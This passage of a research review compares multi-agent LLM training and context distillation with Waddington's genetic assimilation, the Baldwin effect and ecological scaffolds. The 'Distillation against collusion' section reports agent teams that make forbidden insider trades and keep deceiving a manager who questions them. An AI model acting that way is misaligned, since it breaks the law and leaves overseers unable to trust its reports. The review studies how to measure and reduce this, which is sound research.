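Most of the team's improvement seems to come from better searching rather than better coordination. Training only the leader and the answerer raised accuracy by about one point over the untrained team. The fully trained team beat its teacher by 2.6 points, but it also made 5.4 searches per question while the teacher made 2.9, and the experiment did not compare them at the same number of searches.

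Sun and colleagues removed only the training signal. At test time, the leader's prompt still tells it to break complex questions into single facts, avoid repeated queries, and answer once the reports contain everything needed. Software still passes the subtasks and reports between roles. The results therefore don't show whether the model would organize a search team without these instructions.

### Giving each member its own weights

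When agents share a single set of weights, any differences between their roles have to come from the prompts. In *MAS-OPD*, Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate copy of a small model for each of two roles. On programming problems, a coder writes a solution while a tester writes tests. If the two disagree, each decides whether to revise its work.

The teacher, Qwen3-14B, scores each token twice, once as if it held the student's role $r_i$ and once as if it held the other role $r_j$. Leaving out the preceding tokens, the training weight is

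$$A_k = \log\frac{\pi_T(y_k \mid u, r_i)}{\pi_{\theta_i}(y_k \mid x_i)} + \lambda \log\frac{\pi_T(y_k \mid u, r_i)}{\pi_T(y_k \mid u, r_j)},$$

where $x_i$ is the student's input and $u$ is the same input without the role. The first term is ordinary on-policy distillation. The second is positive for tokens that suit the student's own role better. Suppose the teacher would write a certain test case with probability 0.20 as the tester and 0.05 as the coder. The second term is then $\lambda \ln 4 \approx 1.39\lambda$ for the tester and $-1.39\lambda$ for the coder.

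During training, the teacher also sees a verifier's verdict on whose earlier output was wrong. The students never see it, which makes this part a form of context distillation. After training, the agents settled more of their disagreements correctly than a pair whose teacher had no verdicts. Untrained agents mostly erred by abandoning correct work. Distillation without verdicts reduced that error but left some agents changing their work too rarely, and adding verdicts helped with both problems.

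On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, a pair of 1.7-billion-parameter models improved from 20.7 to 27.8 percent, compared with 23.7 percent for the best rival method. Swapping the two trained models between roles lowered their accuracy, so their weights had specialized. The researchers conclude that mismatched prompts can't explain the loss because swapping the untrained models did no harm, but the untrained models are identical copies, so swapping them could not have changed anything.

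Here too, only the training signal is missing at test time, since both agents keep their role prompts and the software still reports their disagreements. A more informative test would give both trained models the same neutral prompt and check whether one still writes code and the other still tests it.

### Distillation against collusion

Coordination can also make a group behave worse. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) places models in a simulated investment firm where they receive confidential information that they must not trade on. In the team version, one agent gathers information, a second recommends a strategy, and a third decides and reports to a manager. The researchers counted how often the third agent made the forbidden trade, concealed the reason in its report, and kept concealing it when the manager asked directly. They tested seven open models under four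 sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, such as a threat that the firm would close.

In each model family, the teacher was the smallest model, fine-tuned on about 10,000 general examples of honesty. Each student received the same fine-tuning, then wrote its own replies to about 9,800 further prompts and learned to match the teacher's probabilities by minimizing reverse KL. None of this data involved the trading scenario. The table gives the percentage of all runs in which the model kept up the deception throughout the manager's questions.

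| Setting | Before training | After honesty fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, all conditions | 31 | 16 | 6 |
| Team, all conditions | 62 | 30 | 15 |
| Team, firm under threat, instructed to act ethically | 80 | 12 | 3 |
| Team, firm under threat, no ethical instruction | 87 | 61 | 35 |

The fall from 80 to 3 percent is the main result, but the last row is more informative about internalization. Without the ethical instruction, the trained teams still deceived the manager in 35 percent of runs under the same threat, so much of their honesty evidently depended on the prompt.

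Teams were also twice as likely as single agents to keep up the deception before training and 2.5 times as likely afterwards, though both rates were much lower by then. This makes sense, since each model practiced honesty alone, with no training in how to respond to a colleague's bad suggestion.

Distillation usually, but not always, brought an extra benefit. With Llama-3.1-8B under threat, almost doubling the fine-tuning data lowered the team's rate only from 28 to 26 percent, while distillation lowered it to 7 percent. In teams of DeepSeek-Llama-8B, the rate rose slightly after distillation, from 10.8 to 11.7 percent. General ability mostly held up, and the largest loss was 3.2 points on school mathematics.

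"Collusion" may also be too strong a word for what the rates measure. Single agents and teams that made the trade lied about it equally often, in about 91 percent of cases, so working in a team mainly made the trade more likely. Some transcripts contain an agreed cover story, but the same rates could arise if the third agent just followed its colleagues' advice. The final tests removed only the training signal, and the agents kept their role prompts and speaking order.

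### Deleting role prompts without training

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) removed the role prompts from teams with no special training. Three copies of a model worked in turn on mathematics problems as planner, executor and reviewer. In the comparison teams, all three copies got the same short prompt asking them to continue the work and give their current best answer.

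Without roles, the division of labor largely disappeared. All three agents gave their own full answer in the first round at least 85 percent of the time, compared with at most 12 percent with roles. Some of this increase is because the new prompt asks for an answer. Accuracy on the first submitted answer didn't fall for any of the three models.

Teams without roles did better after a wrong first answer. With one model, gemma-4, they eventually solved 61 percent of such problems, compared with 22 percent for teams with roles. An outside evaluator gave hints after each wrong submission, but the reviewer often refused to submit anything, so the team with roles got fewer hints. When the researchers kept the role prompts but submitted an answer every round, the share of problems this team eventually solved, measured on a subset, rose from 20 to 61 percent.

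These are the pre-training scores for a group withdrawal test, and they suggest two precautions. Researchers have to measure the organization separately from accuracy, because accuracy can hold steady or improve while the organization collapses. They also have to avoid deleting information along with a prompt. The original team received the evaluator's hints through a slot in the role prompts. Without roles or hints, gemma-4 recovered from only 5 percent of its wrong first answers, which would have made the roles look essential if the missing hints had been overlooked.

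The coordinator stayed in every version, because a program still made the agents speak in a fixed order.

### Roles that emerge in training

In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained seven agents that had no role prompts to remove. The agents shared a river and an orchard in a simple video game. Eating apples earns points, but apples grow only while the river is clean, and cleaning it earns nothing. The agents used the same small model, each with its own LoRA adapter, and were trained by reinforcement learning with the team's total points as the reward.

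In the run the researchers examined, three agents became eaters, three became cleaners, and one hardly moved. The team averaged 93 apples per game. The apple counts reported for the three eaters add up to nearly twice that, so I trust the split in roles more than the numbers. A team that shared one adapter averaged 0.1, because every agent learned the same behavior and half the work went undone.

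This is the closest any of these experiments comes to an organization held in weights, since no coordinator or prompt assigned the roles. But the researchers never imposed an organization from outside, so the group had none to absorb. The agents also still relied on central software to list their feasible actions and plan their movements. Whoever starts the team has to load the right mix of adapters, since seven copies of an eater would presumably leave the river dirty.

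A team can also score highly without cooperating. In a cooking game where either player could make soup alone, one agent did nearly all the work while the other waited in 72 percent of its decisions. In another kitchen, the players could make soup only by passing ingredients across a counter, so the trained pair must have cooperated to deliver 7.6 soups per game.

### Organization that stays outside, and unfamiliar partners

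Other projects improve how a group is organized but store the improvements outside the members' weights. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) describes a search for better role prompts, teamwork norms and discussion steps, which remain in place as text. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes Puppeteer, which trains a central model to choose the next agent. The other agents' weights stay fixed, so the central model can't be removed. *ExRole* (2026) derives roles from a team's past behavior, but a fixed rule outside the model assigns each role its instructions and adapter.

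*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (2025) uses a critic with access to all information during training and drops the critic at deployment, which again removes only the training signal.

Coordination may break down once outside constraints are removed. *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) reports that a model acting as manager stopped delegating and investigated the problem itself when it gained access to the code. Restricting it to text made it delegate again. The paper attributes this behavior to training that rewards models for doing whole tasks alone.

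*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models also struggled to coordinate with independently developed agents, even in very simple games. It attributes this to a poor grasp of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about what the partner believes. The study did not train the models to coordinate or remove a scaffold, so its results are another baseline.

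Cooperative partners don't necessarily have a lasting effect on an agent either. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), agents played ten rounds of an investment game in groups that included reliably cooperative members. When they moved to a new setting without those partners, they were not significantly more generous overall than agents from ordinary groups. The experiment changed only the agents' context, so it provides little evidence about what training could do.

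### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies trains a group with role prompts or a coordinator and then tests it without them. The closest test involves a single agent. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) used reinforcement learning with a long prompt to train an agent to use no more access than its task required. Cutting the prompt to one line lowered the rate of safe success from 97.6 to 97.4 percent for the trained agent and from 61.7 to 58.0 percent for the untrained one. Since the long prompt added less than four points even without training, most of the trained agent's skill must have come from the reinforcement learning.

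A group version could use the five contract reviewers:

1. Score five untrained copies of a model on new contracts under four conditions: with both the role prompts and the page-assigning program, with only the prompts, with only the program, and with neither. The message channel, the token limits and any outside feedback stay the same throughout.
2. Train one group with both supports. Train a second group for the same time with neither, to see what practice alone achieves.
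3. Score both groups under all four conditions.
4. Replace one member with a copy from a separate training run, and then with a different model.

The researchers would need to record how many problems the group finds, how many pages it covers, and how many of those pages it reads more than once. If the five copies can't communicate and each picks one of the five 100-page parts at random, they cover on average $1 - (4/5)^5$, or 67 percent, of the contract, and all of it only 3.8 percent of the time. If every copy reads the whole contract, the group covers 100 percent but doesn't divide the work. A group that organizes itself should cover nearly all the pages with little repetition.

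The last step matters because members that train together can settle on a private convention, such as giving the opening pages to whoever speaks first. The group could then pass every test among its own members but fail when a newcomer speaks first and asks for the last hundred pages.

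## How far the comparison with genetic assimilation holds

A prompted behavior that persists after the prompt is removed resembles genetic assimilation in Waddington's fruit flies, whose altered wing veins persisted without the heat that first produced them. Biologists have also modeled when a group of cells keeps an organization that its surroundings first imposed. The missing experiment on the contract reviewers would test something similar. In both comparisons, the outcomes are more alike than the mechanisms.

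### Waddington's fruit flies

Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, started with a wild Edinburgh strain of fruit fly whose wings were always normal at 25 °C. He heated pupae (the stage between larva and adult) to 40 °C for four hours, and about a third became "crossveinless" adults, in which a small vein that crosses the wing was broken or missing. He then bred one line only from flies that were crossveinless after the heat and another only from flies whose wings were still normal. In every generation he also raised some pupae from the first line without heat.

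The table gives the percentage of crossveinless flies.

| Generation | Bred for the trait, heated | Bred for the trait, not heated | Bred against the trait, heated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.8 | 0 | 33.8 |
| 5 | 62.2 | 0 | 34.1 |
| 10 | 70.7 | 0 | 23.5 |
| 14 | 78.8 | a few flies | 7.7 |
| 16 | 84.9 | 1–2 | 6.7 |
| 23 | 96.7 | – | 13.6 |

The response jumped in generation 5 partly because Waddington from then on heated pupae only when they were 21 to 23 hours old, when heat worked best. His preliminary note, *Selection of the genetic basis of an acquired character* (1951), places the first unheated crossveinless flies in the twelfth generation. It also gives a response of over 90 percent after 15 generations, which the later table reaches only in generation 17, so he had probably just changed where he started counting.

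By generation 16, selection had raised the share of heated flies that were crossveinless from 34 to 85 percent. The trait still depended mostly on heat, since only one or two in a hundred unheated flies were crossveinless. Waddington then mated those unheated crossveinless flies and kept selecting among their descendants without heat. Four of the resulting lines were 67 to 95 percent crossveinless at 25 °C and nearly 100 percent at 18 °C.

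Waddington therefore selected first for the response to the trigger and then for the trait without it. Context distillation starts at the second stage, because from the first training step its loss scores the student without the prompt. Waddington distinguished the two stages. In *Selection of the Genetic Basis for an Acquired Character*, he replied to Begg, a critic who had run his own selection experiment, that persistence under normal conditions "was the essential point".

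He got a similar result with another trait and trigger. Ether vapor makes some fly embryos develop into adults with what looks like a second thorax, a condition called bithorax. After about 20 generations of breeding from such flies, some bithorax flies appeared without ether. In *The genetic basis of the ‘Assimilated Bithorax’ stock*, Waddington (1957) traced this partly to many genes spread over all the chromosomes, and partly to a condition on the X chromosome that acted through the mother. In an otherwise ordinary strain, the maternal condition caused some bithorax offspring without ether but didn't make the offspring more responsive to ether. Evidently, a trait can appear without its trigger for different reasons than it appears strongly in response to the trigger.

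### Hidden variation and thresholds

Waddington explained his results by canalization, the tendency of development to reach the same end result despite small differences in genes or surroundings. Some flies carry more genes that weaken the vein than others do, but development compensates and they all grow normal wings. A strong enough shock overwhelms the compensation, so a breeder can see which flies are closest to losing the vein. Over the generations, selection brings the relevant genes together. Waddington thought selection also stabilized the new form until it was as reliable as the old one.

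A simpler account needs only a threshold. Suppose each fly has a liability $\ell$, the summed effect of all its vein-weakening genes, and the vein breaks when the liability passes $t$. Heat adds an amount $s$. A heated fly is then crossveinless if

$$\ell + s > t,$$

and an unheated one only if $\ell > t$. If liabilities follow a bell curve, the figures for generation 16 give a rough size for $s$. With heat, 85 percent of flies were crossveinless, so the average fly was about 1.0 standard deviation over the line. Without heat, 1 to 2 percent were, so the average fly was 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations short of it. Heat was therefore worth a little over three standard deviations. On the same scale, only about one fly in 4,000 to 13,000 of the original strain would have been crossveinless without heat, which Waddington could easily have missed. The estimate is rough because he changed the timing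 of the heat along the way.

The threshold account explains why selecting only among heated flies eventually produces flies that show the trait without heat, and it doesn't require selection to stabilize anything. Waddington's data can't easily separate the two explanations. He looked for one set of genes that prepares the new path of development and another that replaces the heat as a switch, but found little evidence of a clean division between the two.

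Language models can have a similar threshold. Suppose a model always writes its most probable next token, and training gradually raises the probability that it begins a rationale. That probability could rise from 1 to 40 percent without changing any answer, as long as one alternative stays more probable. A little more training could then make the rationale appear every time. An experimenter who looked only at the answers would see no internalization for most of the training, while measuring the probabilities would reveal it earlier.

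### Whether the heat caused new mutations

Waddington gave three reasons to believe that the strain already contained all the necessary genes, in which case breeding only had to bring them together. First, the lines responded to selection immediately, so useful variation must have existed at the start. Second, the final lines differed from the original strain in many genes, which would take many separate mutations. Third, each generation was too large for a mutation in a single fly to spread so quickly.

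His table supports the first reason less clearly than he suggests. In the line bred for the trait, the response to heat fell from 34 to 23 percent in the first generation and stayed there for two more. By generation 3, the response in the line bred against the trait had fallen further, to 16 percent, so selection was already separating the two lines. Waddington's strongest argument is probably that attempts to repeat the process with inbred lines, which have little genetic variety, failed. Noble quotes it from Waddington's 1957 book in *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics*.

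In 2017, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues repeated Waddington's design with DNA sequencing. According to Genes to Genomes, a genetics blog, they found that new mutations can also drive assimilation. These included small deletions and insertions of transposable elements (stretches of DNA that can move around the genome), which the heat had set in motion. This weakens Waddington's third reason, because heat could cause mutations in many flies at once. It doesn't explain why inbred lines failed, since heat should cause mutations in them too. Both processes probably occur, in proportions that may differ between strains.

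Noble's view that Waddington should count as a Lamarckian stretches the term. A Lamarckian holds that organisms can pass on characteristics they acquire during life, but no process in the experiment copied a heated fly's broken vein into its genes. Waddington kept the flies whose genes made a break likely, and even if heat caused some of the mutations, he still had to pick out the useful ones. He also pointed out that crossveinless wings are not known to help flies withstand heat. He had chosen the trait arbitrarily from several abnormalities that the heat produced.

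### The Baldwin effect

In the Baldwin effect, which James Baldwin proposed in 1896, a behavior that animals first have to learn becomes innate. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* divides the effect into two parts. First, an animal with only part of an instinct can learn the rest, so evolution can favor partial instincts that would otherwise be useless. Second, learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes, so if the environment stays the same, evolution gradually replaces learning with instinct.

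The second part of the Baldwin effect resembles genetic assimilation, but the first has no counterpart in Waddington's experiment. His flies benefited from their response to heat only because he chose the flies that showed it for breeding, whereas a learned behavior has to help an organism survive and reproduce. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, warn against equating the Baldwin effect with genetic assimilation.

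The best-known model of the effect is a 1987 simulation by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan, which Turney describes in detail. Each of 1,000 individuals has 20 genes, and each gene controls one switch. A gene can set its switch correctly, set it wrongly, or leave it undecided. At the start, half the genes are undecided, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. An individual gets up to 1,000 random guesses at its undecided switches. If all 20 switches are right after $i$ guesses, its fitness is

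$$F = 1 + \frac{19\,(1000 - i)}{1000},$$

and if it never succeeds, its fitness is 1. An individual born with every switch right has the maximum fitness of 20. A single wrong gene makes success impossible, and having 19 switches right is worth no more than having none right. Without learning, evolution therefore gets no sign that it is close.

After 50 generations, the average individual had 11 right genes and 9 undecided ones. Such an individual has a 1 in 512 chance of success on each guess and succeeds within 1,000 guesses about 86 percent of the time, which gives a mean fitness of about 11.6. Without learning, 50 generations would cover only 50,000 of about a million gene combinations, and the expected fitness would stay at about 1.

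Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that this shows only that evolution favors the ability to learn, because the behavior had not become innate while nine genes were still undecided. They ran the simulation until all 1,000 individuals had the same genes. The fully innate solution took over in 16.7 percent of runs, after about 2,000 generations on average. They estimate that the chance without learning is about 1 in 10 million, extrapolating from runs with better starting genes. So learning made the innate solution far more likely, but in most runs every individual ended up with a wrong or undecided gene at the same position, which made that solution impossible.

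Making learning easier helped the innate solution take over, but only up to a point. With 20 genes, its chance of taking over peaked at about 250 guesses per individual. With many more guesses, an individual that still had to learn a little did almost as well as one born with the answer, so selection hardly favored the innate solution.

Learning isn't always necessary either. Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved their problem, and they argued that mating would break up a good combination of genes faster than it could spread. Santos and colleagues showed that the combination should spread once it appears. When they started with half the genes right and none undecided, the combination took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. The starting share of right genes matters because the chance that a random individual has all 20 right is about one in a million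 when the share is half, and about one in a trillion when it is a quarter.

### Small transformers that shift from prompt to weights

In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) directly compare language-model training with genetic assimilation. They liken the use of information in a prompt to an animal's flexible response within its lifetime, and learning in the weights to evolution. On this analogy, evolutionary theory predicts that a model will store a stable task in its weights, and will rely on the prompt when the task keeps changing and the prompt is reliable.

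They tested this on transformers with four layers. In one task, the model had to label a handwritten character as 0 or 1. The prompt contained a labeled example of the same character, so the model could either copy that label or remember the character's label from training. Ku and colleagues varied how often the true labels changed and how often the label in the prompt was correct. To find out which source a model used, they gave it prompts that contradicted the current labels and computed

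$$S = \frac{E_{\text{weights}}}{E_{\text{context}} + E_{\text{weights}}},$$

where $E_{\text{weights}}$ is the model's error against the labels it was training on and $E_{\text{context}}$ is its error against the labels in the prompt. A score near 1 means that the model follows the prompt, and a score near 0 means that it relies on its weights.

When the true labels never changed, models relied first on the prompt and then gradually on their weights, much as one would expect from genetic assimilation. But when the prompt was always correct, they kept using it even though the labels were stable. Biologists would expect a stable environment to remove the flexible response, because maintaining flexibility takes resources. Ku and colleagues suggest that using a prompt may take a transformer almost no resources, or that memorizing labels for 1,623 characters may take too many.

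In a second task, predicting points on a wave, the model shifted the other way, from relying on its weights to relying on the prompt. The same happened in the character task when it had only 100 characters instead of 1,623. Assimilation is therefore not a general tendency of these models, which first learn whichever strategy is easier.

Ku and colleagues compare only the function of the two kinds of learning and don't claim a shared mechanism. They leave open whether early reliance on prompts helps a model store difficult skills later, which would be a kind of Baldwin effect. They trained tiny models on correct answers rather than on the models' own prompted behavior. The experiment therefore supports a comparison between evolution and ordinary training better than one between evolution and distillation.

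The comparison does suggest why distillation hides the prompt from the student. If the prompt is always present and reliably produces the behavior, training may never move that behavior into the weights. Similarly, in Fontanari and Santos's simulations, selection for innate solutions weakened when learning was very easy. Inoculation prompting deliberately uses a related effect to tie an unwanted trait to its prompt.

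### Groups that depend on an outside structure

*Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) describes how an outside structure, called an ecological scaffold, can lead separate cells to evolve as a group. The scaffold divides cells into distinct groups, lets groups give rise to new ones, and makes the new groups resemble the old. Those three properties are enough for natural selection to act on groups.

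Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, gives the example of pond bacteria that need oxygen from the surface. They can form mats there only by anchoring them to reeds, since the mats don't float, and the spacing of the reeds keeps the mats apart. When a mat collapses, cells from another mat can settle on the empty reed, so mats in effect reproduce, though no cell can build a larger organism. Selection can then favor cells that grow slowly but make longer-lasting mats.

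Rainey also reports a laboratory version. Sixty wells each held an equal mixture of red and green fluorescent bacteria, which together look yellow. Every 48 hours, the experimenters kept 30 of the 60 communities and started two new ones from each. When they chose the 30 at random, the faster-growing green bacteria had taken over after 35 rounds. When they chose the yellowest communities, mixtures of red and green survived. This is good evidence that outside selection can hold a group together against its members' short-term interests, but the experimenters never stopped selecting to see whether the mixtures would last without it.

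The next step would be endogenization, which Bourrat and colleagues define as the evolution of properties that let a group persist without its ecological scaffold. For instance, cells might evolve an extracellular matrix that holds them together after the scaffold is gone. Rainey expects continued selection on the two-colored communities to favor interactions between red and green cells that keep the mixture stable.

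Most scaffolds around language models give instructions, as when a program assigns pages to each of five contract reviewers. An ecological scaffold such as a reed only changes which behaviors benefit a bacterium. A closer equivalent for language models would be a token limit so tight that no copy could read more than 100 pages, which would reward the group for dividing the contract without specifying how.

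### When an organization survives its scaffold

*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) models this problem with particles that could stand for cells. The particles live on patches that each start with $R$ units of resources. Each time a particle uses a unit, it either duplicates or leaves to found a group on an empty patch. When a patch runs out, every particle still on it dies and the patch's resources return to $R$.

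In the first version, each particle inherits a fixed probability of duplicating. Selection favors a single value for each patch size, so the trait evolves when the patch size changes and evolves back when the patch size returns to its original value. The organization therefore disappears when the scaffold is removed.

In the second version, a particle responds to company. If there are $n$ particles on its patch, it duplicates with probability

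$$p(\theta, n) = \begin{cases} \theta & \text{if } n = 1 \\ 1 - \theta & \text{if } n > 1. \end{cases}$$

At $\theta = 0.5$, particles ignore each other. At $\theta = 1$, a particle always duplicates when alone and always leaves when others are present, so a patch sends out $R/2$ founders, the maximum possible. In large patches ($R = 100$), a population can evolve to a stable state at either this perfect coordination or about $\theta = 0.41$. A fitness valley, lowest at about $\theta = 0.66$, separates the two, so a population at 0.41 can't reach perfect coordination by small improvements. In small patches ($R = 20$), the valley disappears and only perfect coordination is stable.

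Doulcier and colleagues let a population settle in large patches, shrank the patches for a while, and then restored them. If the small patches lasted long enough for the population to cross the valley, coordination survived. If they ended too soon, the population went back to about 0.41. Intermediate periods sometimes worked and sometimes didn't, because useful mutations arrive at random. An organization can survive this way under three conditions:

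1. Both the organized and the unorganized state are stable without the scaffold.
2. The unorganized state is unstable with the scaffold.
3. The scaffold lasts until the population has passed the valley.

The model also suggests that an organization can spread beyond the conditions that produced it. In a simulation with 980 patches of widely varying size, coordination evolved only in patches with fewer than about 39 units, then spread into larger patches and displaced the uncoordinated particles there.

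These results show that endogenization is possible but give little evidence of how common it is. Removing the scaffold only made the patches larger, so the boundaries between groups still came from outside. A perfectly coordinated group has only one or two particles at any moment, and the lasting effect tended to disappear in larger groups.

The contract reviewers could face a similar valley, although Doulcier and colleagues don't discuss AI. A reviewer gains nothing by announcing its pages unless the others listen, and nothing by listening unless another reviewer makes announcements. Both use tokens, so training without outside help might leave all five copies ignoring one another, even if a self-organized group would do much better. Training under a tight token limit might get them past that point. When all five share one set of weights, each update changes every member at once, which could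 make the valley easier to cross than it is for a rare mutant.

To test whether the organization is stable in the biologists' sense, researchers would have to relax the limit and keep training. Weights don't change after training stops, so surviving in a group with fixed weights is a much easier test than surviving further evolution.

### Comparing flies with distilled models

Ku and colleagues support only the general parallels in the table below. The entries about distillation and the comparisons marked as inferences go beyond their claims.

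| Feature | Waddington's flies | Distilled models | Match | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger reveals an existing capacity | Heat exposes genetic differences | A prompt brings out behavior the model can already produce, but may also add information | Partial | Ku and colleagues compare prompts with flexible responses |
| The trait persists without the trigger | 67–95% of flies in the final lines | The student often keeps most of the prompt's benefit | Good | Ku and colleagues compare this with the shift to weights |
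| The trigger's return has no effect | Waddington doesn't report heating the final lines | The prompt's return often changes the answers | Uncertain | Ku and colleagues expect this; the comparison with distilled models is an inference |
| What changes | The mixture of genes in a population | One set of weights | Poor | Inference |
| Where the new trait comes from | The breeder keeps flies that show it | Training copies it from prompted answers | Poor | Inference |
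| Whether it survives further change | Mostly stable for seven or eight generations of weak selection for it | Depends on what later training rewards | Partial | Inference |

The first match is only partial because a prompt can either bring out an ability the model already has or supply new information. An instruction to show one's reasoning brings out an ability, since the model can already reason. It works like heat, which carries no information about how to build a fly's wing without a crossvein. A prompt that names an invented person's coach supplies the answer itself, and training on it adds a fact that the weights never held. New mutations would be a closer comparison for such facts than hidden variation, though mutations arise without regard to what would be useful.

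Thresholds and prompts differ on the third feature. Under the threshold account, heat can only push a fly further over the threshold, so reapplying it should never make the trait rarer. But restoring the prompt often made Wang and colleagues' distilled models less accurate, though the drop was usually smaller when they were also trained to give the same answers with and without the prompt (context invariance). In Waddington's final lines, the trait no longer depended on the heat shock but could still depend on the ordinary temperature. One line was 67 percent crossveinless at 25 °C and 99 percent at 18 °C.

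The last row matters for anyone who fine-tunes a distilled model again. Waddington continued to breed from crossveinless flies, so the stability of his lines doesn't show what would happen without selection. The closest test in a language model is later training on unrelated data. This did little lasting damage to the distilled behavior in some earlier experiments, while rewarding the opposite behavior largely erased it.

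### Copying instead of selecting

Waddington could only select among flies that existed, so he needed a varied population, and inbred lines failed because they lacked variation. A developer can distill a prompt into a single set of weights because training computes which way to change them. On-policy training also uses variation, but only among the answers one model writes, and that model's weights play the role of the whole population.

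The larger difference is where the target comes from. In context distillation, the model's behavior under a prompt in one session becomes the training target for the weights that every later session uses. This is much closer to Lamarck's idea than anything in Waddington's experiment. Turney notes that Lamarckian inheritance, unlike the Baldwin effect, would need a mechanism that changes an organism's genes according to its own experience. Noble recounts that August Weismann cut off the tails of five generations of mice and found no effect on their offspring. Gradient training supplies the missing mechanism, since it can write an acquired behavior directly into the weights that later copies inherit.

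This makes distillation fast but less selective. Heat gave Waddington's flies other abnormalities too, and he ignored all but one. Distillation copies whatever the prompted teacher does, including mistakes such as labeling Turkish as English, unless the developer filters the examples first. A developer who has an answer key can restore some of the breeder's choice by checking answers against it before training.

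### Which training methods come closest

Reinforcement learning without a teacher is closer to Waddington's method than distillation is, because the model doesn't copy a prompted answer. It writes several answers, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. But the selection acts on the answers of one model, and often there is no outside trigger to remove. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a small model rewarded mainly for correct answers began to produce self-questioning text more often. That looks like selection for a capacity the model already had, but not assimilation, because no scaffold had first brought it out.

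To reproduce Waddington's first stage, a developer would train a model with the scaffold in place, reward only the results, and then test the model without the scaffold. The experiment that trained an agent to use no more access than its task required came fairly close, but the agent's long prompt had helped so little before training that there was little to assimilate.

Search over harnesses, as in EvoIn, involves a different kind of selection, among environments for the same weights. It is as if Waddington had tried many kinds of shock to find the one that produced the most crossveinless flies. The weights change only afterward, when the model is trained to imitate successful attempts. This second step is closer to Lamarckian inheritance of acquired traits.

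Turney suggests, without having tested it, that the Baldwin effect may require only simultaneous searches in two related spaces, not evolution. If so, a system that alternated between improving its harness and training its weights might show something similar. The harness would first make a weak model useful, and training would later make parts of the harness unnecessary. Researchers would still have to check that the harness was becoming simpler, because Hinton and Nowlan's population kept many of its undecided genes even as its fitness rose.

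A closer copy of Waddington's design would begin with many differently trained versions of a model. Researchers would give them all the same prompt, keep those that responded most strongly, combine their weights to make a new generation, and test a sample of each generation without the prompt. This would probably be an inefficient way to remove the need for a prompt, but it could show whether responsiveness to the prompt and persistence of the behavior without it rise together or can change independently, as the ether response and the maternal effect did in the bithorax flies.

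### Whether replacing a group with one model is endogenization

Under Bourrat and colleagues' definition, a group that endogenizes its organization must still exist after the outside structure is gone. The term doesn't fit when one student model replaces five debating agents, because the group no longer exists. The group was the scaffold, and the student has assimilated some of its results.

One of Rainey's examples makes the boundary less clear. He suggests in an extreme case the green bacterium might acquire the gene for the red color. Every descendant would then carry both colors, and the community could stay yellow without anyone selecting for an even mixture. Rainey counts this among the ways a partnership might stop needing its scaffold, and it closely resembles a single model that has learned the work of several. But the community would keep its color while losing the relationship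 between two kinds of cell. Similarly, student models trained on debates usually became more accurate, but there was little evidence that they had learned how the debaters interacted.

Rainey extends the theory to partnerships between people and their AI devices. He argues that a person and an AI device could evolve as a unit if children received copies of the algorithms on their parents' devices. His argument concerns inheritance across human generations, so it is not direct evidence about groups of language models.

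Training several agents to coordinate is the better candidate for endogenization, but no existing training experiment has imposed an organization from outside and then removed it. The contract reviewers would qualify if a program or a tight limit first made them divide the pages, and they kept dividing them through further training after that constraint was removed.
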